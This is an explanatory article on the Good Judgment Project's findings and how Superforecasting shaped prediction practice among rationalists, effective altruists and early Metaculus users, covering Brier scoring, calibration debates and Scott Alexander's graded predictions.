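# How Superforecasting influenced rationalist and effective altruist forecasting, 2015 to 2018

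## What the Good Judgment Project found, 2011 to 2015

*Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, was published in September 2015. It describes the Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led to victory in a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community, and it bases its advice on the project's findings. Its readers included members of two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists, the community around the websites Less Wrong and Slate Star Codex, try to reason better by using probability and the psychology of bias. Effective altruists use evidence and estimates to decide how to do the most good. People in both groups were putting numbers on their beliefs before 2015, so it is hard to separate what the book changed from what it confirmed.

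Before the tournament, Tetlock had collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. As Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), that study had no public winners or losers, so it gave the experts little reason to do their best.

### The tournament

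The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In 2011 it asked five university-based teams to give daily probabilities for a list of geopolitical questions. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each team built its own platform and found its own forecasters, but all the teams answered the same questions. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Others concerned the Russian presidency, oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. IARPA wanted the questions worded precisely enough that nobody could argue afterwards about how to settle them.

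The first two years produced 199 scored questions. They stayed open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). The contest between universities ended after the second year. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA then stopped funding the other four teams, and the Good Judgment Project competed for two more years against control groups, intelligence analysts and set benchmarks.

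### How to score a forecast

IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, the average squared error of probability forecasts, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, the simpler of the two versions in use squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), giving a scale from 0 to 1. The original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

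Suppose someone makes many forecasts of 80%, and 80% of the events happen. Each forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 0.32 on the 0 to 2 scale. According to Kokotajlo's 2019 review for the research group AI Impacts, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, 0.32 was roughly a middling score in this tournament. A forecaster who always answered 50% would get 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 0.5 on the 0 to 2 scale.

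Sources use both Brier score scales, sometimes on the same page. The 2014 paper by Mellers and colleagues reports scores from 0 to 2, while *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the 0 to 1 scale for data from the same project. A later chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, has a worked example that uses the formula for one scale, which comes to 0.32 as printed, but gives the answer on the other, 0.16. Mary Pat Campbell, an actuary who joined for the fourth season, explained the 0 to 1 version in *Forecasting & Futurism* (2015) and warned that the project used a different one. Doug Lorch, the best individual forecaster of the second year, scored 0.14 on the 0 to 2 scale. The average for all forecasters in the data of Friedman and colleagues is 0.153 on the 0 to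 1 scale, so a reader who overlooked the difference in scales would take Lorch for an average participant.

The Brier score depends on two separate skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that things called 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. If 30% of a set of questions end in "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% to every one has perfect calibration but no resolution, and scores 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale. To do better, the forecaster has to work out which questions will end in "yes". In the formula that Mellers and colleagues use, the Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the outcomes are, which forecasters cannot control.

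Tetlock advises forecasters to begin with the outside view, an estimate that starts from how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it cautiously with the inside view, which starts from the details of the case. A September 2011 question about whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year shows how this works and how it can fail. The project's best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate for such events in a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed quietly. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the 0 to 2 scale, about what a steady forecast of 15% would have scored, and did worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

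### How the project produced its forecasts

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people, who were mostly American and 83% male. The project paid participants $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their accuracy. The results therefore describe what a self-selected, highly educated group can do.

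The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module, which took about 45 minutes at first and never more than an hour in later years. One version taught probabilistic reasoning, including how to look for comparison classes, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. In the first year, another version taught scenario building. The project also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, where members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticize each other's.

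At the end of each year the project picked the top 2% of its forecasters and called them superforecasters. The researchers chose that cut-off, and the scores have no natural break there. The first group had 60 members, the best five from each experimental condition, and they spent the second year in five elite teams of 12.

In the last step, the algorithm gave more weight to people with a good record or greater effort, and less to old forecasts. It then combined the probabilities as odds and pushed the result towards 0 or 1, which is known as extremizing. The version that Mellers and colleagues describe in their 2019 chapter raises the combined odds to a single exponent. If the combined forecast is 70%, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. With an exponent of 2 (chosen here for easy arithmetic), the odds become 5.44, which is a probability of about 84%. The reasoning is that each person has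 only part of the evidence, so if several people reach 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them.

The case for extremizing is less certain. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the summary page that Kokotajlo's review accompanies, cites an unnamed expert who thought more recent data showed that extremizing's success in the tournament was a fluke. Extremizing should bring small gains most of the time and a large loss occasionally. An anonymous remark is weak evidence, but the worry is sensible, and a few hundred questions may not include enough of the rare losses to settle it.

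### The margins, and where they came from

Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best algorithm beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of its control group by 60%. The control group consisted of volunteers who worked alone without training. The book gives figures of 60% for the first year and 78% for the second. "Better by 60%" appears to mean a Brier score 60% lower. IARPA had asked for a lead of 20% in the first year and 50% by the fourth, so the project passed the final target in its first year.

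Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how much each method improved accuracy. Better recruitment and retention added about 10%, training about 10%, and teams or prediction markets about 10%. The algorithm added a further 35% over an unweighted average. These figures can't be added together because they have different baselines (the first is a comparison with rival programs, the second with untrained volunteers). The largest gain came from pooling many people's forecasts, which a reader of the book who forecasts alone cannot do.

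The better-known result is that superforecasters were more accurate than trained volunteers in ordinary teams, averaging 0.25 against 0.40 on the 0 to 2 scale in the first week of a question and 0.07 against 0.16 in the last. Much of their advantage was in resolution. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that for two years in a row the group did not fall back towards the average, though some experts the project had asked beforehand expected its lucky members to do so. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next among all forecasters was 0.65. Both numbers, which Kokotajlo takes from the book, are hard to reconcile with the idea that good forecasters are mostly lucky.

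The project's results are weaker evidence about why the superforecasters stayed so good. The project called all of its top performers superforecasters and put them in elite teams together, leaving no equally good group outside for comparison. Members of those teams made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. This makes the effects of talent, effort and good teammates hard to separate, and Tetlock and colleagues asked how well these people would have done without the label.

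*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) links accuracy among forecasters in general to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent, and frequent updating. According to *Superforecasting*, "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating and self-improvement, is roughly three times as strong a predictor of becoming a superforecaster as intelligence. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and found neither data nor a measurable definition of "perpetual beta". The claim appeals to people who want to improve themselves, but it should carry little weight until someone publishes the data.

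### Did the training work?

The training experiment is the part of the project that matters most to a private reader, because anyone can do an hour of reading. The project compared trained and untrained people, all working individually, in each of the four years. The scores in the table are on the 0 to 2 scale.

| Year | Untrained people | Their mean score | Trained people | Their mean score | Improvement |
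|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

The first row shows the probability training. Another 113 people had scenario training that year and improved by 11%. The effect is modest, but it appeared every year, which is impressive for a module of under an hour. However, the comparison includes only people who tried more than 30 questions, so it leaves out those who lost interest.

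Which part of the training helped is less clear. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. According to AI Impacts, forecasts marked with comparison classes (the outside view) had an average score of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for the next-best principle. This is the project's main evidence for the outside view, but it is only a correlation. The same data link post-mortem analysis with bad forecasts, and the project's explanation was that people write post-mortems after they have failed. The good scores for comparison classes may also reflect when forecasters used them. Kokotajlo suspected that questions with an obvious comparison class may simply be easier.

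Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) raised a more serious challenge in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*. Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so a good score might reflect easy questions and late answers. The paper reanalyzed the first two years of data using statistical models that separate ability from these choices. In the best-fitting models, the effects of teams and training shrank, largely vanished or in some cases reversed. Strategic choices of questions and timing also helped distinguish superforecasters from other forecasters.

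In their original 2014 analysis, Mellers and colleagues had tried to account for this problem by standardizing scores within each question. They also found that both effects survived when they controlled for the date of the first forecast and the number of updates. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replied that choosing which questions to answer, and when, is part of good forecasting, and proposed a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period.

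Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. Training raised scores under the tournament's rules, and that finding is fairly secure because participants were randomly assigned. No experiment has yet tested whether training makes people better at forecasting when they choose neither the question nor the day, which is the skill most readers of the book would want.

### Did the volunteers beat the intelligence analysts?

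Tetlock, in a description Kokotajlo quotes, says the project outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. The comparison was therefore between two pooled forecasts, made by different people and pooled by different methods. This is narrower than the most quotable claim about the project, that amateurs beat professional analysts with access to secrets by 25% to 30%. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write that intelligent lay people could be 30% more accurate than the professionals.

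Tetlock added that the superforecasters' 25% to 30% margin over the analysts' market was about the same as their lead over the project's own prediction market of volunteers, a detail that retellings usually omit. This suggests that the two markets were about equally good. If so, classified information gave the analysts surprisingly little advantage, and much of the superforecasters' margin came from selecting the best people and pooling their forecasts well, which an agency could do with its own analysts. The comparison gives no reason to think that a typical volunteer would beat a typical analyst.

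### How fine should a probability be?

The book advises forecasters to distinguish as many degrees of doubt as the problem permits. To test whether fine distinctions carry information, Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, rounded them, and looked at how much worse the scores became. With seven equal categories, close to what intelligence reports use, the average Brier score rose by 1.9% for all forecasters and by 40.4% for superforecasters. (The 2019 chapter prints 10.4% for the latter, but the slides *Returns to Precision* also have 40.4%.)

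The large figure can mislead because superforecasters' scores were tiny to begin with. They often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 and were right. A forecast of 2% for something that does not happen scores 0.0004 on the 0 to 1 scale. Rounding to seven equal categories changes the 2% to about 7%, which scores 0.005. That is almost thirteen times as much, but still very good. The superforecasters' median loss was 10.2% with the equal categories, and only 1.7% with the categories US intelligence adopted in 2015, which are narrower at the ends.

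Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 0.1 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Kokotajlo first wrote that this happened at 0.05 and concluded that superforecasters were using every percentage point, but he corrected the figure to 0.1 after a reader objected. The loss at 0.05 was not significant, though a small loss could have been missed. Such fine distinctions matter less for other forecasters, since about three quarters of all forecasts in the data were already multiples of 5%.

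### The horizon

All of these results concern the near future. Friedman and colleagues analysed forecasts made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and they state that the data cannot show how precision and accuracy are related over several years. Most questions ran for less than a year because IARPA needed to settle them during the tournament. Tetlock's earlier study looked further ahead and found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance at about five years. In *Superforecasting*, he wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. People later applied his methods to forecasts about AI, many of which looked more than ten years ahead.

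## How rationalists and effective altruists took up scored prediction, 2015 to 2018

Rationalists were writing about calibration well before *Superforecasting* came out. In the Sequences, the hundreds of posts that are Less Wrong's founding texts, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the psychology of bias and urged readers to treat beliefs as probabilities. By 2009 the site's readers could use PredictionBook, a public prediction log. A user entered a claim, a probability and a date, and others could add their own probabilities. PredictionBook then calculated how often each person's 60% or 90% predictions had come true. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that began running workshops in 2012, used calibration exercises in which people answered factual questions, said how sure they were of each answer, and then checked how often they had been right.

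Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, left the best public record of scored prediction. He published a list of predictions for 2014, graded it when the year ended, and did the same every year afterwards. The first list covered a year that ended about nine months before *Superforecasting* appeared. Tetlock may still have had some influence on it, since the Good Judgment Project had been running since 2011 and people often cited his 2005 study of experts.

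It is harder to say how common these habits were. Advice about calibration is much easier to agree with than to follow, and a blogger's lists and a website for volunteers don't show how many Less Wrong readers ever scored a prediction.

### The reviews

The warmest early review came from the economist Bryan Caplan, who called himself an "unabashed Tetlock fanboy" on the blog Econlib in October 2015. His highlights included the claim about "perpetual beta" and the claim that superforecasters' predictions became less accurate even when rounded to the nearest 0.05. Alexander repeated the rounding claim in his own review, but Friedman and colleagues later found a weaker effect.

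Alexander was less enthusiastic about the book in his February 2016 review on Slate Star Codex. He objected to the idea that the project had discovered a special kind of person. He wrote that "two percent of forecasters were in the top two percent" and that Tetlock then named them superforecasters. He thought it reasonable to study what the best forecasters had in common, but he saw no evidence of a gap between them and everyone else.

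Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book on his blog Bayesian Investor in January 2017, had been a superforecaster himself. He traded in the project's prediction markets, which used automated market makers, programs that always offer to buy or sell. In two of his four years, weaknesses in these programs let him score well without understanding the issues very deeply. Those scores qualified him as a superforecaster for the final season, when the project had a better market maker and he no longer did well. His is only one case, and most superforecasters kept their status from year to year, but it shows that skills other than foresight could put someone in the top 2%.

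Alexander also said that rationalists already knew most of the book's advice. He found it "pretty much the same stuff" as the Sequences and much of CFAR's work, because they all drew on the same research in cognitive science. He thought the book would be of limited use to people who knew that research, but great for anyone who needed "a high-status and official-looking book" to justify it. After many readers asked whether this was too dismissive, he added a note agreeing that the project was important as evidence that the techniques work. But he thought that someone who already knew the techniques could get that evidence faster from a study or a news article.

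That concession is significant because the project had tested its training in a randomized experiment, while the Sequences could explain why such techniques ought to help. Alexander mentioned no comparable test of anything that Less Wrong or CFAR taught. For readers like him, the project mainly provided better evidence for familiar advice.

McCluskey also found the material familiar. He estimated that 40% of the book repeated Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 15% repeated *The Wisdom of Crowds* and 15% repeated *How to Measure Anything*. He advised most people to read those three books instead.

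McCluskey had a more serious doubt about whether teams of superforecasters would stay reliable when their forecasts mattered. Teams relied on to judge whether Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction would have faced pressure that the project's volunteers never felt, and might have attracted partisans. He expected prediction markets to hold up better, because anyone who wants to keep a price wrong has to keep losing money to traders who notice.

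The project could not test this, since its markets used play money. Tim Minto, a superforecaster, explained in a comment on Caplan's review that the project did compare teams and markets in its fourth season, with 130 superforecasters in teams and 130 in a market. The teams' combined forecast scored better. Minto recalled that three ambiguous questions accounted for the whole difference. Another participant checked the scores and replied that the teams had won on 111 questions and lost on 24.

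### How Alexander graded his predictions

Alexander's lists covered politics, technology, the economy, his blog and his private life. *2020 Predictions*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog that succeeded Slate Star Codex, shows his method. He gave each statement a probability, such as 60% that Kim Jong-un would be alive and in power at the end of the year. After the year ended, he marked the statements true or false, leaving out any that were too confusing to judge or depended on something that never happened.

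He then reversed every prediction below 50%, so that a 10% chance of something became a 90% chance of the opposite. He grouped the predictions by confidence level and graphed how often the predictions in each group came true. Perfect calibration is a diagonal line on this graph. Points below the line mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

He tried not to research the questions or look up market prices, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019), which reads his posts aloud. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2021) that he aimed to calibrate his sense of how much he knew, and he did not present himself as an expert on the topics.

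Caplan praised Alexander's yearly posts in Econlib (2017), and readers there compared the number of predictions in each: 59 for 2014, 99 for 2016 and 105 for 2017. For 2015, one reader counted 35 and another 55. The 2018 list had 100, which Alexander graded in January 2019. One of Caplan's readers copied out the 2016 results, which the table shows beside those for 2020.

| Stated probability | Right in 2016 | Hit rate | Right in 2020 | Hit rate |
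|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 62% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 57% | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 81% | 15 of 21 | 71% |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 81% | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 94% | 16 of 19 | 84% |
| 95% | 9 of 9 | 100% | too few to judge | |
| 99% | 3 of 3 | 100% | none | |

Of Alexander's 95 predictions for 2016, 74 came true. Perfect calibration would have produced about 70, so he was slightly underconfident, if the difference wasn't just chance. One reader suggested raising his probabilities by 5 to 10 percentage points, but he had made too few predictions at each confidence level to justify that. Someone whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time in the long run would still get at least 13 out of 16 right about a quarter of the time.

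The problem in 2020 was different, because one wrong belief could spoil many predictions at once. Alexander went from about 4% underconfident in 2019 to about 10% overconfident in 2020. He traced most of his 2020 mistakes to two errors, one of which was expecting the COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did. When many predictions share an error like this, a list of a hundred contains far fewer than a hundred independent tests. Alexander wondered whether some overconfidence in a very strange year was a fault at all, since a forecaster who allows for rare upheavals should look a little underconfident in ordinary years.

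The 2016 figures also give a Brier score of 0.152 on the 0 to 1 scale. That is almost exactly the average for all forecasters in the Good Judgment Project data that Friedman and colleagues used, but the match means very little because Alexander chose his own questions. *Superforecasting* makes the same point with the weather in Phoenix, where anyone can get an excellent score in June by always predicting sun. Alexander made his lists harder in 2018 by dropping the very unlikely events for which he entered the same number every year, such as a coup in the United States (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2018).

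Other people took up the habit. One of Caplan's readers had made a similar list for 2016 and turned out to be "pretty overconfident". On Less Wrong, *SSC predicts 2017* invited readers to vote on Alexander's predictions, which added other people's forecasts on the same questions, something his own posts lacked. *My predictions for 2018 and a template for yours* (2018) combined its author's graded predictions for 2017 with a form for readers to complete, in the hope of spreading the habit.

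By February 2018 Alexander thought the yearly lists were reaching "the limit of their usefulness" (Slate Star Codex, 2018), and he made a five-year list as well. McCluskey responded with his own probabilities (Bayesian Investor, 2018). These forecasters were a handful of enthusiasts, and several were responding directly to Alexander, who had started the practice before *Superforecasting* came out.

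### What can a 50% prediction show?

Alexander had made three predictions at 50% for 2015: that Jeb Bush would be the top-polling Republican candidate, that oil would end the year above $60 a barrel, and that he would not get any new girlfriends. All three were wrong. A 0% hit rate looks terrible on a calibration graph, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three independent 50% predictions wrong one time in eight.

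Alexander's readers raised the more basic objection that he could have turned any of the three misses into a hit by reversing its wording, without changing his opinion. A 50% chance that Bush leads the polls is also a 50% chance that he does not. This problem does not arise at 80%, because reversing an 80% prediction produces a 20% prediction, which the grading method turns back into the original. Readers suggested choosing the wording by coin flip, using 50.1% instead, or leaving out the 50% group.

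A Less Wrong user called jbay worked through the problem in *A note about calibration of confidence*, dated 4 January 2016 on GreaterWrong, another site for reading Less Wrong. jbay proposed counting every prediction together with its reverse. At 50%, exactly one of each pair comes true, so the hit rate is always 50% and nobody can be badly calibrated or show skill at that level.

A 50% prediction receives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Well-calibrated predictions at 80% average 0.16, so predicting 50% whenever a question is difficult worsens a forecaster's score.

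One commenter argued that the 50% group could still be informative if forecasters always stated the more specific claim. In a race between ten candidates, a forecaster would predict that a particular candidate wins. If such predictions came true only 10% of the time, the forecaster would learn that their reasons for favoring particular candidates were poor. jbay replied that "more specific" has no consistent definition when the forecaster considers both sides equally likely, and that scoring the probabilities for all ten candidates would reveal the mistake anyway.

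jbay is right about calibration, but the commenter's idea has some use. Someone who always words 50% predictions as changes from the present, and finds that most of them fail, has learned that they expect too much change. They have learned it from the rule about wording, though, and Alexander's lists had no such rule. He later conceded the main point while keeping the predictions, because there were things he was "genuinely 50-50 unsure of", as he explained in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020).

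### Can a calibrated forecaster be useless?

The argument over 50% is a special case of a broader complaint that forecasters can be well calibrated without knowing much. jbay showed how to fake good calibration with a list of statements about winning the lottery on particular days, without buying a ticket. The outcomes were never in doubt, but by negating some of the statements and assigning modest probabilities to all of them, jbay could produce an almost perfect calibration graph.

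Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who had priced bets and traded for a living, described a subtler version in 2020. Suppose half of someone's 75% predictions are certain to come true and the other half are coin flips. Together they come true 75% of the time, so the calibration graph looks perfect. Their average Brier score is 0.1875 on the 0 to 1 scale. If the forecaster had labelled the two kinds 100% and 50%, the average would have been 0.125. The Brier score therefore reflects a failure of resolution that the graph doesn't show.

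Mowshowitz thought one of Alexander's later lists had a similar weakness. Alexander had given Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Kamala Harris and Beto O'Rourke each a 20% chance of leading the Democratic field at the end of 2019. Mowshowitz argued that the four had never been equally likely to lead, even though the predictions look well calibrated as a group because one of the candidates did. Alexander replied that he had given Biden a higher chance than the market did at the time, and had made money betting on it.

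Alexander accepted most of the criticism of calibration but defended its use where there is no market price to compare a forecast with. No market covers whether a particular person would be happier if they quit their job, for example, and he said calibration is one of the few checks available for such questions. This is a good reason for people to keep a log of their own predictions, but it doesn't justify trusting someone else's forecasts because their calibration graph looks good. In *Evaluating 2021 ACX predictions*, Mowshowitz still called calibration "a small part of making good predictions". As a partial remedy, jbay suggested letting someone else choose the questions, as IARPA had done in the tournament.

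### Was the Brexit forecast wrong?

Just before the June 2016 referendum, Tetlock's superforecasters put the chance that Britain would vote to leave the European Union at roughly 25%. Britain voted to leave. Alexander and Mowshowitz later agreed that the superforecasters had done as well as they could with the information they had, but disagreed about what to call such a forecast. Alexander was inclined to call it "intelligently-made but wrong", because it gave the winning side less than 50%. Mowshowitz thought the word "wrong" did harm, because most people never see a forecaster's long-term score and, if they treat every such forecast as an error, will end up admiring pundits who claim certainty and are sometimes lucky.

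The 25% forecast scored 0.5625 on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better. That is more than twice the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. But events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 25% chance should still happen about a quarter of the time. The result was twice as likely if the true chance was 50% as if it was 25%, which is weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimate was too low.

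A better criticism is that the evidence available before the vote didn't justify the forecast. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that the polls had been essentially tied and that no other evidence justified putting Leave below 40%. Mowshowitz thought the polls had favored Remain, but by too little to settle the matter. If the reader was right, the superforecasters' 25% forecast for Leave was a mistake when they made it, regardless of which side won.

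### Calibration training at the Open Philanthropy Project

Effective altruists had a practical reason to care about forecasting. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker in the movement, often had to guess how likely a grant was to succeed. It gave one criminal justice campaign, for example, a 20% chance of success. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, who was mainly responsible for improving the organization's forecasts, described what he had found in the research and how the organization was responding.

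Muehlhauser had taken an online class from Hubbard Decision Research, the firm of Douglas Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*. The class was a short version of an exercise that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980. Two participants from other organizations were grossly overconfident on the first set of questions but perfectly calibrated on the last. Muehlhauser found this inspiring, and Open Philanthropy hired developers to build a calibration game for its staff and later released the game to the public.

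Much of the evidence he cited was far older than the Good Judgment Project. In one experiment, people attended eleven sessions, answering 200 general knowledge questions in each and then seeing how well calibrated they had been. Those who began badly calibrated improved substantially after the first round of feedback, but later rounds brought no further improvement. Harvard business students, asked for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer, missed 41% of the time before feedback and 23% afterwards, when the target was 2%.

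Hubbard reported better results. By his count, 80% of the people he trained were well calibrated after five exercises, another 10% improved but were still not well calibrated, and 10% did not improve significantly. In 1997 he trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, which sold research on information technology, and gave them 20 predictions about the industry to judge, such as whether Intel would release a particular chip by June. The analysts were almost perfectly calibrated, while 16 of their untrained clients were very overconfident.

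This study was the closest to Open Philanthropy's needs, because it tested people on future events in their own field. Muehlhauser pointed out that he had not seen its details and that Hubbard had not assigned the training at random. The analysts studied the industry for a living, so they might have done better than their clients even without the training.

Unlike Hubbard's study, the Good Judgment Project included a randomized test of an hour's training, which Muehlhauser called "especially compelling". That training covered much more than calibration, however, so its results don't show how much a calibration game would help by itself. Muehlhauser thought it plausible that practice with such games mainly improves calibration, while resolution depends on knowing the subject. He also warned that he had only skimmed many of the studies he cited, and suspected that a closer look would show some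 were deeply flawed.

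## The early years of Metaculus, 2015 to 2018

The website Metaculus opened in late 2015. It relies on prediction aggregation, which combines many people's probabilities into one forecast without a betting market. Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, physicists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, founded it with Max Wainwright, a former postdoctoral researcher. They named it after the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

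Aguirre had helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies such as AI and genetic engineering. The institute needed some idea of how those technologies would develop, and Aguirre wanted to see whether a public website could make the forecasts in place of hired researchers. In February 2016 he told the physics blogger Bee that he also hoped to judge which risky research deserved money. He thought looking for traces of collisions between our universe and others, for example, was worth a few years of a graduate student's time but not a dedicated satellite.

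The Good Judgment Project's results clearly influenced Metaculus by giving Aguirre reason to think a public site could work. In *Predicting the Future (of Life)* (2016), he cited the project's data as evidence that prediction is "a trainable, identifiable, persistent skill". If that is right, a site open to everyone can find its best forecasters by keeping score. He did not cite *Superforecasting*. The book almost certainly came too late to inspire the site, because Metaculus had a question open by 2 October 2015, within weeks of the book's publication.

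### Breaking a catastrophe into smaller questions

Aguirre was frustrated by experts who call a disaster "not very likely" and won't say whether they mean 10% or 0.0001%. Such answers give no guidance on how much to spend on preventing it. But people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, so he proposed breaking a rare catastrophe into a chain of easier questions. His example was a path to nuclear war that began in Estonia:

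1. Will there be significant protests by ethnic Russians in Estonia in the next five years?
2. If there are protests, will NATO significantly increase its forces there?
3. If there are protests, will ten or more demonstrators die?
4. If NATO sends more forces and the protests turn violent, will a military conflict follow?

If forecasters gave hypothetical answers of 20%, 50%, 10% and 5%, multiplying them would give a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, for this path to a conflict. A nuclear war would need further steps, and the total risk would include every other path.

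Aguirre's third question is conditional only on protests taking place, but multiplying the answers requires the chance of deaths when NATO has also sent more forces, which could be different. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four answers is twice as high as it should be, the product is 16 times too high.

Such a chain is also hard to check against events. If nothing happens in Estonia, the last three questions never get an answer, so nobody learns who forecast them well. Aguirre accepted that his map of the future would be highly imperfect, but thought it better than no map. That seems right, because critics can at least see which step in the chain they disagree with. But the early site had only yes-or-no questions, and in February 2016 Aguirre still listed conditional questions among his plans.

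### How the site worked

Anyone could suggest a question, and moderators edited and approved it. Users gave each event a probability between 1% and 99%, and could argue about it in the comments. In December 2015, AAVSO's *Scientific prediction markets*, a notice to amateur astronomers who observe variable stars, invited them to think of questions for Metaculus.

Until November 2023, Metaculus players earned points partly for accuracy and partly for doing better than other players. The system's designers wanted players to have no reason to state anything except the probability they believed. They also wanted to give a large reward to someone who disagreed with everyone else and was right, but only a small one to someone who went along with a strong consensus.

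The scoring formula combined logarithmic scores with simulated bets against the crowd. The logarithmic comparison between a player and the crowd was the logarithm of the probability the player gave to the actual outcome, minus the logarithm of the crowd's probability for it. On the site's scale, a player who said 80% when everyone else said 50% gained about 69 points if the event happened and lost about 134 if it did not. If everyone else also said 80%, the player got zero. The site then multiplied the result by a factor that grew with the number of players. Another part of the score ignored other players, so people still earned points for agreeing with a crowd that turned out to be right.

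The community forecast was at first the plain median of users' forecasts. In June 2017 the site added the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records and corrected for typical errors. Aguirre explained in the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017) that when users gave something a 95% chance, it happened more like 80% of the time, so the site could adjust their forecasts. Users saw only the median while a question was open, because Aguirre feared that they would all copy the better forecast.

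The Metaculus Prediction seems to have been only slightly more accurate than the community forecast. By March 2023, according to *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, their Brier scores were 0.122 and 0.126 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is an improvement of about 3%, whereas the Good Judgment Project's algorithm beat an unweighted average by about 35%. The baselines differ, because the Metaculus community forecast was by then a median that gave recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus users could also see each other's forecasts, which may have left less independent information for an algorithm to combine.

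### Early accuracy

By July 2016 Metaculus had about 1,300 registered users, according to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*. A review of more than 2,000 of their predictions found that events they had called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. They had given Britain a 32% chance of voting to leave the European Union, compared with the superforecasters' 25%.

Some time after October 2016, a user checked the calibration of Metaculus predictions in more detail in *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are*. The check covered 71 settled questions and 3,723 final predictions by individuals. Predictions of 90% came true about 85% of the time and predictions of 95% about 90% of the time, which was better than the user had expected. The most extreme predictions did much worse. Events given a 1% chance happened about 40% of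 the time, and those given a 99% chance happened about 80% of the time.

The 40% figure is startling, but all these predictions concerned the same 71 questions, so a few unexpected outcomes could have surprised many people at once. The medians were mostly well calibrated, except at around 30% to 40%, where events happened less often than predicted.

### The gravitational wave question

One of the site's first questions shows how much a score can depend on a deadline. LIGO, an American observatory, was looking for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein had predicted. Metaculus' *Will advanced LIGO announce discovery of gravitational waves by Jan. 31 2016?* (2015) attracted only ten forecasters, whose final median was 65%. With so few people, the forecast could change sharply, and it fell from 75% to 54% in a day in early November, according to a dataset on Hugging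 Face.

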